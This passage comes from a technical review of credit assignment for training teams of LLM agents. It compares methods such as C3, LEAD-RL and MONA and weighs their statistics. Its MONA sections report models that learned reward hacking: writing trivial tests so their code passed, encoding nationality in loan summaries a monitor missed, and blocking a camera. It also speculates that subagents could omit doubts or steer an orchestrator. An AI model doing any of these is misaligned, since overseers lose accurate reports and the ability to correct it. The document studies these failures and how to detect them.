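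### Rerunning the team from one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, estimate each message's contribution without using a critic or removing agents. Their method, C3, goes back to the point just before an agent wrote a message and has the same agent write several alternatives. The rest of the team then continues from each alternative to a final answer, usually more than once. The advantage of a message is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives.

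Suppose a subagent writes four alternative reports and the team continues four times from each, with success rates of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each report's credit is its success rate minus the average of the other three, so the credits are about 0.67, 0, −0.33 and −0.33. This is close to COMA's comparison, except that the later agents respond to each report, and the average covers a sample of reports instead of every possible action.

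Chen and colleagues call the resulting credit exact, meaning that only sampling error remains. Exactness requires a record of everything that could affect the later agents, including tool results, stored memory and decisions about which agent acts next. A developer can restore a recorded search result, or draw a new one if the tool is random. But if a subagent has changed a live website or database, restoring the text of the conversation doesn't undo the change, and the credit is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

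For n alternatives that share B reruns equally, the sampling noise in an advantage has variance

σ² × n² / (B × (n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. With four alternatives and sixteen reruns, this comes to σ²/3. The formula has no term for the number of agents. In six workflows with between two and ten messages to credit, the measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value.

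However, the credit became less reliable in the longest workflow. Chen and colleagues split the reruns of each message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation between the halves, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. By ten agents, the noise had only about doubled, but the differences between the alternatives had almost disappeared. The agent tested in that chain was the first, a reader whose wording had little effect on the answer after nine other agents had worked on it. In the workflow most like an orchestrator with subagents, where a planner briefs two parallel solvers and another agent combines their work, the correlation was 0.28. The number of agents doesn't explain everything, because the workflows also differ in what the agents do. A four-turn workflow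 reached 0.46, compared with 0.16 for a three-agent chain.

On the two-agent chain, the researchers also compared C3 with a critic of the kind COMA uses. They built a reference ranking of alternative messages from 16 fresh reruns of each. C3's ranking, from four reruns, correlated with the reference at 0.69, and the critic's at 0.29. Rankings from two sets of 16 reruns correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3 was already close to the limit.

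They then trained a team of two 4-billion-parameter agents, one of which writes a plan and the other a solution, with three kinds of credit. Each method could use eight rollouts per problem. C3 spent them on two plans with four solutions each, which takes 10 messages instead of the 16 that eight separate rollouts take. The scores, in per cent, are averages over five training runs:

| Credit method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
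|---|---|---|---|
| Critic (MAPPO) | 69.3 | 3.3 | 92.9 |
| Shared credit (MAGRPO) | 74.5 | 5.3 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 93.4 |

This is good evidence that better credit can improve training, because the three methods used the same model, workflow and number of rollouts. But the large gain on MATH500 came with outputs limited to 512 tokens, so the agents trained with C3 may have scored higher partly because they had learned to finish within the limit more often. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the untrained team by an average of 2.26 points over four tests, compared with 1.17 for the critic. That comparison had only one training run per method, and training with shared credit became unstable late in its run.

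C3 measures how a message affects this team's final answers, not how well the message fits the agent's component specification. If the orchestrator answers better when given one confidently stated name than when given a full list, a subagent trained with more accurate credit would probably learn sooner to stop sending the list.

### Cheaper approximations

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses difference credit for two agents, a thinker that reasons about a mathematics problem and a solver that answers it. The method, CCPO, takes the pair's result and subtracts the result when one agent is missing. The thinker gets a credit of 1 if the solver is right with its notes and wrong without them, 0 if the solver is right either way, and −1 if the notes turned a right answer into a wrong one. A thinker that writes nothing useful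 therefore can't earn credit from the solver's success.

Li and colleagues report that this often helped, especially on MATH500 and on several tests unlike the training problems, but the gains varied between models and datasets. They also tried having the agents evaluate themselves and each other, though the checked answer still counted for most of the reward.

Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent puts the next one in a situation it never meets in normal use. A solver trained to expect notes may do badly without them, which would make even mediocre notes look valuable. More reruns don't correct this error. It is the same for every message the thinker might have written at that point, so it doesn't change which notes rank highest, but it does matter when a developer compares or averages credit across agents.

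*Who Deserves the Reward?* presents SHARP, which applies Shapley credit to a planner and its workers, and compares it with single-agent GRPO and other planner-worker systems, including the shared-credit method of Mo and colleagues. Zhang classes SHARP's reward as a hybrid because it also scores tool use. He notices that methods with many reward terms, including SHARP, tend to show smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few. He offers this only as a hypothesis, since the studies use different tasks and baselines. He also says that nobody has worked out how to apply Shapley credit to a team whose size changes during a rollout, as it does in Kimi's swarm.

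*Dr. MAS* (2026) makes the change that takes the least compute, since it needs no reruns. It keeps the shared outcome reward but calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent. This matters when agents take part in different rollouts. Suppose an orchestrator attempts a question eight times. It answers alone in four rollouts and is right each time. In the other four it calls a subagent, and only one of these succeeds. The mean reward over all eight rollouts is 0.625. The subagent's four rollouts average 0.375 below that, so training makes most of what the subagent wrote less likely. The mean over the subagent's own rollouts is 0.25. Its successful rollout is 0.75 above this mean and the other three are each 0.25 below it, so these differences sum to zero.

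In the experiments, training was unstable and improved slowly when all agents shared one mean and standard deviation. Giving each agent its own mean or its own standard deviation helped, and using both gave the steadiest training and the best final result. With an 8-billion-parameter model shared between the roles, *Dr. MAS* scored 54.8% on AIME 2024 and 39.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 50.0% and 35.2% for Stronger-MAS, another method for training teams. When each role had its own model, Dr. MAS scored higher than Stronger-MAS on AIME 2025 (41.5% to 40.0%) but lower on AIME 2024.

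Using a separate average for each agent accounts for when it takes part but doesn't measure its contribution. If two subagents always work in the same rollouts, once each, they get identical advantages even if one does nothing. A developer can tell them apart without reruns by having a judge model grade their reports, as in LEAD-RL.

### Credit for creating a subagent

Few researchers have tried to estimate the value of a single message. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, which he closed in May 2026, 23 assign rewards or credit to agents, 10 to roles and 2 to messages. One of those two rewards messages by the outcome of a debate. The other, C3, estimates what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message. Zhang selected the works himself and doesn't claim to have covered the field, and the count is probably already out of date. Chen and colleagues cite concurrent work that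 reruns a rollout with one message left out.

Zhang also argues that ordinary rollouts don't show whether creating a subagent was a good decision. Suppose an orchestrator usually delegates only after its own search has failed, and succeeds in 40% of the rollouts where it delegates and 70% of those where it doesn't. The success rate may be lower when it delegates because those situations are harder, not because delegating is harmful. To judge the decision, the developer needs to know how often the orchestrator would have succeeded if it had continued alone after the failed search. If that figure is 20%, delegating doubled its chances, but the rollouts where it delegated don't show what would have happened otherwise.

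The gap is smaller for the first decision in a rollout, because every attempt at a question starts from the same point, and a group of attempts may include both choices. Later decisions follow different histories, so two attempts rarely reach the same situation. A developer could restore the state just before the decision and continue the rollout both ways, as C3 does with messages. This requires two or more continuations for each decision, and the branch that delegates includes all of the new subagent's work.

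Shared credit can still train the orchestrator to decide when to create a subagent without estimating the value of each decision, as long as the orchestrator sometimes creates one and sometimes doesn't. Moonshot's temporary bonus for creating subagents helps keep both choices in the data early in training, but it doesn't show which subagents were worth creating.

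## LEAD-RL, a test of shared against filtered credit

Rerunning a team to find out what each agent contributed takes a lot of compute. It takes less to have another model read each subagent's report and judge whether it was useful. Wu, Liu and colleagues at Ant Group, where M-GRPO also originated, took this approach with LEAD-RL, which they described in *From Delegation to Coordination* in November 2026. They compared LEAD-RL with orchestrator-only training and with shared credit, starting all three from the same checkpoint.

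One model acts as both orchestrator and subagent, with a different prompt for each role. The orchestrator can search the web itself or start several subagents at once, up to 16 in a rollout. The same model also checks each subagent's report before the orchestrator sees it, and the final answer before the system submits it. If a check fails, the agent has to do more work.

In one example, the task is to find the total extras (runs not credited to any batter) in a 1980s cricket match identified only by clues, such as a rare kind of dismissal. The orchestrator narrowed the possibilities to five matches and gave each to a different subagent with the same checklist. Four subagents ruled out their matches. The fifth found that its match fitted every clue and had 20 extras in one innings and 14 in the other, so the orchestrator answered 34. If the orchestrator had added the two numbers wrongly,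 shared credit would have penalised all five subagents for its error.

### The gate

The team's only reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system attempts each question four times, and the orchestrator gets its rollout's advantage in full. For each subagent, a judge model labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and a gate then decides whether the team's advantage reaches that subagent. If A is the rollout's advantage, the subagent gets

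- max(A, 0) for a helpful report
- A for a neutral report
- min(A, 0) for a harmful report

In the earlier group of four rollouts, the one that succeeded had an advantage of 1.73 and the others had −0.58. The gate gives:

| Label | Report in the winning rollout | Report in a losing rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.73 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

A harmful report in the winning rollout gets min(1.73, 0) = 0, and a helpful one in a losing rollout gets max(−0.58, 0) = 0, so training ignores both. It doesn't penalise the harmful report or reinforce the helpful one, whereas M-GRPO can reinforce the helpful one.

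To set the size of the subagents' updates, the researchers divide each advantage by the number of subagents in the rollout whose filtered advantage isn't zero, then multiply it by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training. Suppose the winning rollout has one helpful, one neutral and one harmful report. At the start of training, the helpful and neutral reports each get 0.4 × 1.73 / 2, or about 0.35, and the harmful one gets nothing. Without filtering, all three would get about 0.23. The gate therefore shifts a harmful report's share of the credit to the others. In a losing rollout it shifts blame in the same way, so a neutral report takes a larger penalty when another report in the rollout is helpful.

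### What the judge sees

The judge is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much larger than the model being trained. It reads the user's question, the reference answer, the brief, the report, and excerpts from the subagent's tool results. It doesn't see the orchestrator's final answer or whether that answer was right, and it can't search for further evidence.

A helpful report supplies accurate, supported information that brings the team closer to the reference answer. Ruling out a plausible wrong candidate counts, so the four subagents that eliminated their cricket matches could all be labeled helpful. A harmful report makes a confident claim that is materially misleading, for example by endorsing the wrong candidate or inventing evidence. Everything else is neutral, including duplicated work, a cautious search that found nothing, and an unsupported guess, even a correct one.

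Wu and colleagues designed the judge to be cautious. It gives each label a confidence score, and any label scoring below 0.8 becomes neutral. A subagent that reaches a limit on the model's side without producing a report is also labeled neutral, so it shares the credit if its teammates succeed. WideSeek-R1 usually leaves such runs out of the update.

The judge reads at most 8,000 characters of evidence per report, or little more than a thousand words. If a subagent opened many pages, the decisive passage may be on a page that didn't fit, and the judge might then label an accurate report neutral. That report would receive ordinary shared credit, but the error wouldn't push training in the wrong direction.

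The judge estimates whether a report should have been useful, whereas the counterfactual methods test what would have happened without it. The judge may therefore label a report helpful even if the orchestrator ignored it. Skipping the counterfactual test saves compute, but it also means that a higher rate of reports labeled helpful doesn't necessarily lead to more right answers.

### Results on BrowseComp

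The controlled comparison used Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters that uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers gave it supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example rollouts. They then trained three versions from that checkpoint on the same data, chose a checkpoint of each with the same validation questions, and tested them on BrowseComp:

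| Version | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403.37 | 1.35 |
| Orchestrator-only training | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 421.76 | 1.42 |
| Joint training, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323.30 | 1.39 |
| Joint training, filtered credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244.22 | 1.71 |

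Critical steps here count only tool calls, and the speedup is the ratio of all tool calls to critical steps.

Reinforcement learning contributed little to the final accuracy. In the same system, the original Ling-3-Flash scored 58.0%. Supervised fine-tuning added 14.5 points, and LEAD-RL added one more point. The other two versions were less accurate than the checkpoint they started from. Hong and colleagues found that joint training outperformed orchestrator-only training throughout, but their subagents' reward included a grade for each subtask.

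The original model was slightly more accurate without subagents (59.0%) than with them. After all the training, it scored 66.5% without subagents and 73.5% with them, so it had learned to benefit from delegation. It may have learned this mainly from the example rollouts. The researchers report no test of the fine-tuned model without subagents, so their results can't rule this out.

LEAD-RL had a larger effect on the number of steps. It needed 24.5% fewer critical steps than shared credit and 39.5% fewer than the fine-tuned model, though the reward didn't penalise long rollouts. But the original model needed only 251 critical steps, with a speedup of 1.69. Fine-tuning had made the system more accurate but much slower, and LEAD-RL restored roughly the original speed without losing the accuracy.

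Multiplying critical steps by the speedup gives a rough estimate of total steps. By this estimate, shared credit took about 449 steps per question and LEAD-RL about 418, only 7% fewer. Most of LEAD-RL's shorter critical path therefore came from running more of the work in parallel. LEAD-RL would reduce waiting time much more than it would reduce the developer's bill.

### Fewer helpful reports under shared credit

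Shared credit lowered the share of helpful reports from 27.11% to 21.15%. Neutral reports rose from 60% to 65%, while harmful ones rose by only about one point. The decline therefore came mostly from more reports that were redundant, inconclusive or poorly supported, rather than misleading. With the subagents' weights fixed, the share of helpful reports stayed almost the same.

This may be the effect of the misassigned credit that Wu and colleagues set out to correct. Such errors should average out over enough rollouts, but the shared-credit run lasted only 34 updates of 32 questions each, which may have been too few. Alternatively, the orchestrator may have changed. If it learned to send two subagents after the same fact, the judge would label the second report neutral even if the subagent had searched well. Running both versions of the subagent on one fixed set of briefs would help separate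 these explanations.

The lower rate of helpful reports didn't clearly reduce accuracy. Shared credit scored 0.61 points higher than orchestrator-only training, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Orchestrator-only training had a much higher share of helpful reports and a lower share of harmful ones. The orchestrator may have learned to manage with weaker reports under shared credit, or the labels may miss much of what makes a report useful to it.

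### How firm the differences are

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). LEAD-RL's lead over shared credit is therefore about 32 questions, and its lead over the fine-tuned model is about 13.

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb for how far such a difference might vary by chance. When two models answer the same N questions once each, the standard error of the difference is roughly

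√(p × (1 − p) / N)

where p is their accuracy. With p = 0.72 and N = 1,266, this is about 1.26 percentage points. Researchers conventionally want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered credit over orchestrator-only training | 3.10 | 2.5 |
| Filtered credit over shared credit | 2.49 | 2.0 |
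| Fine-tuning only over orchestrator-only training | 2.11 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning only over shared credit | 1.50 | 1.2 |
| Filtered credit over fine-tuning only | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Shared credit over orchestrator-only training | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The main result, the advantage of filtered over shared credit, has borderline statistical significance. It is also one of six possible comparisons, which makes it less convincing. There is no good evidence that LEAD-RL improved the model's accuracy beyond what supervised fine-tuning had achieved. Answering every question several times would reduce the noise, because Sida Wang found that randomness in a model's answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. But LEAD-RL uses about 430 million tokens on each pass through the benchmark.

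These standard errors leave out variation between training runs, and the paper reports one run of each version. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, gives a two-point accuracy gain from a single run as an example of an indefensible claim. How much runs vary depends on the setting. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed scored near 76, and the third scored 68.7. Reinforcement learning on code was much steadier in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), where the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models.

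If each version of Ling-3-Flash varied by 0.5 points between runs, the standard error would rise to about 1.4 points, and LEAD-RL's lead over shared credit would be 1.7 standard errors. If each varied by a full point, the lead would fall to 1.3 standard errors. The reduction in critical steps is probably too large to be due to chance in testing, although a second training run might give a different figure.

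The runs also had different lengths. The appendix shows 35 updates for orchestrator-only training, 34 for shared credit and 60 for LEAD-RL, which gave the researchers a longer series of LEAD-RL checkpoints to choose from. At update 30, smoothed accuracy on the training questions was 55.06% with shared credit and 55.19% with filtered credit, but the system took 226 critical steps with shared credit and 132 with filtered credit. Filtering therefore shortened the critical path at an equal amount of training but did not noticeably improve accuracy. After about 50 updates, LEAD-RL's critical path began to lengthen too, without a sustained gain in accuracy.

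Something other than credit assignment may have caused the other two versions to lose accuracy. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a single search agent with the same basic algorithm, GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Its accuracy on a sample of BrowseComp questions fell from 55.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 47.0%. They attribute the drop to rollouts that outgrew the context window, and accuracy rose to 61.6% after they compressed long histories and corrected how training weighted the pieces. Long rollouts may also have hurt orchestrator-only training of Ling-3-Flash, since that version had the longest critical path.

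Pang and colleagues also found that search agents sometimes retrieve BrowseComp's answers from pages that reproduce the test. Blocking those pages lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 5.1 points in the five models they checked. *From Delegation to Coordination* doesn't mention blocking them, and a small difference in how often each version found leaked answers could account for part of a 2.49-point gap.

### A judge that trains and measures

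DeepSeek V4 Pro judges whether final answers are right and labels the reports, both during training and in the evaluation. Its accuracy judgements are less worrying than its labels, which leave more room for bias. To judge accuracy, it only has to compare a short answer with a known one, and all three trained versions learned from the same kind of verdict.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. A constant bias affects every version equally, so it can't explain a difference between their scores. But a model can learn to write in a way that exploits the bias. For instance, LEAD-RL's subagents could learn that an extra citation or a firmer tone gets a neutral report rated helpful. Their rate of helpful reports would then rise without any improvement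 in their research.

LEAD-RL trained on the judge's labels, so its rise to 31.52% partly reflects how well it learned to satisfy the judge. The shared-credit version never trained on them, so its fall to 21.15% is better evidence of a real change in the reports. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, measures harm by Shapley credit instead of a judge's opinion, and it reduced harmful subagent calls from 5.48% to 4.40%. The two studies' rates aren't comparable, because a misleading report that the orchestrator ignored may count as harmful in LEAD-RL but not in SHARP.

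A second judge would help show how much of the rise is genuine. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same outputs every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other model's level off, the trained model is probably exploiting the training judge. LEAD-RL has no such check. It also has no control that filters out the same number of reports at random, which would show whether the labels matter or the subagents just benefit from fewer noisy updates.

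### Is filtered credit a form of process supervision?

Wu and colleagues say that the rubric filters misassigned credit and doesn't add a process reward. It's true that the label never changes the team's reward. But it does change the update, and for reports with a helpful or harmful label the gate is equivalent to

A / 2 + c × |A| / 2

where c is 1 for helpful and −1 for harmful. Half of the team's advantage remains, and the label adds or subtracts an equal amount. In the losing rollout, a helpful report gets −0.29 + 0.29 = 0. In the winning one, a harmful report gets 0.87 − 0.87 = 0.

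Suppose that in all four rollouts a subagent writes a report that the judge rates helpful but that has no effect on the answer. Under shared credit, the subagent's advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, which average to zero. After the gate they are 1.73, 0, 0 and 0, which average to 0.43. If the judge rated all four reports harmful, the average would be −0.43. The update favours reports the judge rates helpful even when they make no difference to the team's success, so it no longer follows the gradient of the team's reward.

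Filtered credit can even oppose the gradient that shared credit follows. For example, a confidently wrong report might prompt the orchestrator to check the claim and find the right page. If this happened often, shared credit would make such reports more common. Filtered credit could only make them rarer, because the judge determines the direction of any update for a labelled report, and the outcome determines only whether there is an update.

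That amounts to process supervision for only part of the subagents' work, because neutral reports get the outcome's advantage unchanged, and about 59% of reports were neutral even in the final LEAD-RL model. A report that names the right candidate without evidence would be labeled neutral, so the subagent could still gain from the team's success. If the subagent confidently endorses the wrong candidate, its report is labeled harmful and it can't gain.

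LEAD-RL also differs from Ought's proposal because its judge uses the reference answer. Two subagents might search with equal care and each rely on a page that looks trustworthy. If one of the pages is wrong, the subagent that used it may get a harmful label because the judge has the answer. The label therefore depends partly on how the subtask turned out. This method also requires a question with a known answer, so it wouldn't help with the long-range forecasts for which Ought wanted process supervision.

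The gate does limit how much a subagent can gain by pleasing the judge. When all four rollouts have the same outcome, the labels have no effect. Several other methods restrict process scores, in different ways:

- Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use them only when every attempt at a question fails, which is exactly when LEAD-RL ignores its labels.
- *ReCode* (2025) counts them only for programs that pass their tests.
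- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses them to choose which rollouts to train on, without adding them to the reward.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a video-editing run without such a restriction, which added a process reward with a fixed weight. After 30 updates the process reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell, and 44.1% of the rollouts hit a limit before they finished, compared with 0.3% under outcome-only training. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely prevented this. LEAD-RL halves the weight of its subagents' updates during training but keeps using the labels to the end.

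LEAD-RL's rubric can also serve as a partial component specification for the subagent. A tester could give the subagent fixed briefs from questions with known answers and count the rubric's labels, without running the orchestrator. The test would show whether the subagent supports its claims and avoids misleading ones, but not whether it lists every relevant source or keeps to its brief, because the rubric covers neither.

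The orchestrator gets no label, so its briefs receive the full −0.58 in a failed rollout even if they were clear and well divided, and the full 1.73 in a successful one even if they were careless. Since both roles share weights and the subagents' updates count for at most 0.4 of the orchestrator's, most of the training signal still comes directly from the final answer.

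## MONA and what an early step learns from the final reward

When a subagent shares the credit for a final answer, training rewards its report for what the orchestrator does later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of credit to a single model that works in successive steps. They found that this credit can train the model to use an early step for something other than its stated job, even when a grader also scores that step directly. The alternative to this training that they developed at Google DeepMind is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

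### Two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that brings the most reward over the rest of the rollout. If a_i is the action at step i and s_i is the situation in which the model takes it, training tries to maximise

r(s_i, a_i) + expected value of Σ γ^(j − i) × r(s_j, a_j), summed over all later steps j

where r is the reward for a step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the sum over later steps with a judgement:

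r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the step. The approval, r_A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model and can take a long time to make the estimate, but can't look at what the step led to.

An agent trained this way can still learn to prepare for later steps, as long as the overseer understands why the preparation helps. Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the cheating. If the preparatory step looks slightly worse than an honest one, it gets less approval, so training does not favour it.

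MONA is different from grading every step. David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, told Filan (2025) that people who use process supervision to train reasoning models typically reward individual steps but still optimise the sum of those rewards. M-GRPO does something similar when it adds a subtask grade to the final score. In their two experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for the same steps in ordinary training and MONA, so the methods differed only in whether an early step also got credit for later rewards.

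### Tests, then code

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a Python problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code with both the problem and the tests in view. A fixed copy of the model graded each test for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The experiment used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because Google had already trained it so heavily on similar problems that it would otherwise have had little to learn.

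The grade for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Some invented scores, which ignore the length penalty and any discounting, show why that matters:

| Tests | Weighted grade | Reward for the code | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they are easier for the code to pass, whereas MONA reinforces the thorough ones, even though the grader scores them only slightly higher.

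After 300 to 400 training steps, the model under ordinary training was already writing narrower tests than the MONA model. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested sentences and single letters. By about 500 steps, the ordinarily trained model repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it used an already sorted list as its test and wrote code that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained models earned more training reward, but the MONA models' code did better on tests they hadn't written.

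Python's sorting function would have passed the trivial test too, but leaving it out saved eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward. The trivial tests also met the grader's stated criteria, since each was valid and correct. A small gain in the next step was enough for training to change the part of the job that the grader's criteria didn't cover.

Filan asked why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since simple tests are the easiest to get right. Lindner thought this was probably mainly because the grader gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but the grader's scoring and the model's existing tendencies probably kept the tests thorough. A subagent might still write reports with little detail under MONA if its grader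 doesn't reward completeness.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same kind of model read an invented loan application and summarised the relevant facts. It then used only the summary to accept or reject the application. A monitor subtracted up to 1 from the summary's reward for mentioning or hinting at the applicant's nationality. The decision received a reward of 1 if it matched the dataset's label and -1 otherwise.

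The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the label every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the score fell sharply. The summaries conveyed nationality through their wording without stating it. MONA scored about 0.4 whether or not the nationality was changed.

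The monitor probably did not teach the model to hide nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality increased it, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The pressure to convey it came from the reward for the decision.

The researchers also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, this copy earned almost as much reward from them as the trained model did, but later it earned only about half as much. The summary step had first learned to influence an ordinary reader, and then the two steps adapted to each other, much as partners in a game can develop private conventions.

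In a further test, the researchers trained the summary step with MONA, but calculated its approval by passing each summary to a frozen model and scoring that model's decision. The model being trained learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen one, and nationality again affected the decisions. So freezing the reader doesn't prevent this kind of drift. Moonshot's orchestrator is in a similar position when it learns to brief fixed subagents, and C3's credit has the same weakness because it also depends on a message's effects.

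### Blocking the camera

In the third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a small simulated grid, usually four squares by four, to study longer sequences of steps. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If pushing in one box as intended took 8 moves, the agent would earn 0.92. If blocking the camera and pushing in both took 20 moves, it would earn 1.80.

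To calculate the approval, the researchers first trained an expert on the correct goal, then scored each move by the reward the expert could expect if it took over from there. Since the expert wouldn't exploit a blocked camera, blocking it gained no approval. They also varied how many steps ahead the learning agent optimised. At one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. As the number of steps grew, it began to block the camera, starting in positions where few moves were needed.

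Random errors in the approval made the agent less competent, so it had to optimise further ahead to solve the task. Optimising over a certain range of steps still gave good results without cheating, and Lindner told Filan he remembered the range as something like 5 to 15 steps. He expected systematic errors to be more of a problem, because a biased grader might favour the same bad preparation every time.

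To test whether MONA worked only because the agent never happened to try blocking the camera, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked it. MONA training removed this behavior, which shows that MONA changed the incentive as well as what the agent explored.

### What can change in a subagent's report

The loan experiment already resembles an orchestrator with one subagent. One step reads a document and writes a summary, and the next sees only that summary, just as an orchestrator sees only a report. The same weights do both jobs, as in WideSeek-R1, MATPO and LEAD-RL. But the loan model received no briefs from an orchestrator, did no research and had no other subagents beside it. Most of what the experiment implies for subagents is therefore an inference:

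| Possible change | Closest evidence | Status in jointly trained teams |
|---|---|---|
| The report omits doubts or rival candidates | Tests that avoided difficult cases, written by one model | Inferred |
| Its wording steers the orchestrator towards an answer | Loan summaries, written and read by one model | Inferred |
| The subagent works on the user's question instead of the brief | MATPO's prompt includes the question and asks how findings bear on it | Inferred as an effect of training |
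| The subagent contributes little or nothing | Blank turns from ReMA's reasoner | Observed |
| Fewer reports are useful | LEAD-RL's comparison run with shared credit | Observed, cause uncertain |
| The report relies on a shorthand that only its partner understands | Loan summaries that the trained model used better than an untrained one | Inferred |

A subagent could learn to leave doubts out of its reports without any intention to deceive. Suppose a company's website lists eleven directors, and a later filing suggests that one has resigned. A careful report would mention the conflict. But if the orchestrator often wastes its remaining steps on such conflicts, reports that just list ten names will lead to right answers more often, and training will favour them. The subagent may then omit conflicts even when the orchestrator needs to know about them.

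A subagent could also learn how to word a report so that the orchestrator accepts it. MATPO's orchestrator sometimes dropped justified objections to reports. If an orchestrator like that follows firm instructions such as "answer with this name", and the subagent is usually right, shared credit will reinforce the subagent's use of such instructions. A subagent that also sees the user's question could even write the whole answer for the orchestrator to copy.

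A grade for the subtask reduces these incentives only if the grader detects the change. With M-GRPO's weights of 0.4 for the final answer and 0.5 for the grade, an omission that raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected reward. The omission lowers the expected reward overall only if it reduces the grade by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that has no information about the conflicting filing won't lower the grade for leaving it out.

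Some of these changes would be improvements, since an orchestrator may do better without a page of unnecessary caveats. In web research, the final reward usually compares the answer with a known one, whereas Farquhar and colleagues deliberately chose final rewards that conflicted with what they wanted. Where the final check is accurate, the reports can drift without making the answers worse, and the developer may not notice until someone replaces the orchestrator or uses the reports for another purpose.

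### Whether the messages stay readable

The loan summaries remained ordinary English throughout training, but reading them didn't reveal that nationality was affecting the decisions. The researchers found the effect by changing one fact in the source and checking whether the decision changed. A developer who samples reports from a jointly trained system could miss a similar effect. The same test would work there if the developer edited a detail that the subagent's report shouldn't pass on, ran the system again, and checked whether the orchestrator's answer changed.

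Farquhar and colleagues also tested two separate agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit for each auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. While exploring, the agents told each other their limits, dropped hints, and sometimes signalled a limit through the size of a bid. They never settled on any of these methods and eventually bid up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers called the result inconclusive and suspected that training two agents over long episodes had caused difficulties. The experiment shows that agents can discover covert signals while exploring, but it doesn't show that joint training makes those signals permanent.

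Another way to check for a private shorthand is to pair a model with a partner it wasn't trained with. WideSeek-R1's subagents did well in such a test. However, the test can't detect wording that would influence any reader, and the loan summaries also influenced an untrained model.

One contributor to MONA, commenting on a blog post of the same name by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, suggested a related way to keep a model's reasoning understandable. A weaker model would continue from the stronger model's reasoning, and the stronger model would receive the weaker one's reward. This should discourage reasoning that only the stronger model can follow. But the contributor warned that the stronger model might learn to manipulate the weaker one, as the summary step learned to do when a frozen model made the loan decisions.

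### Training a subagent without the final reward

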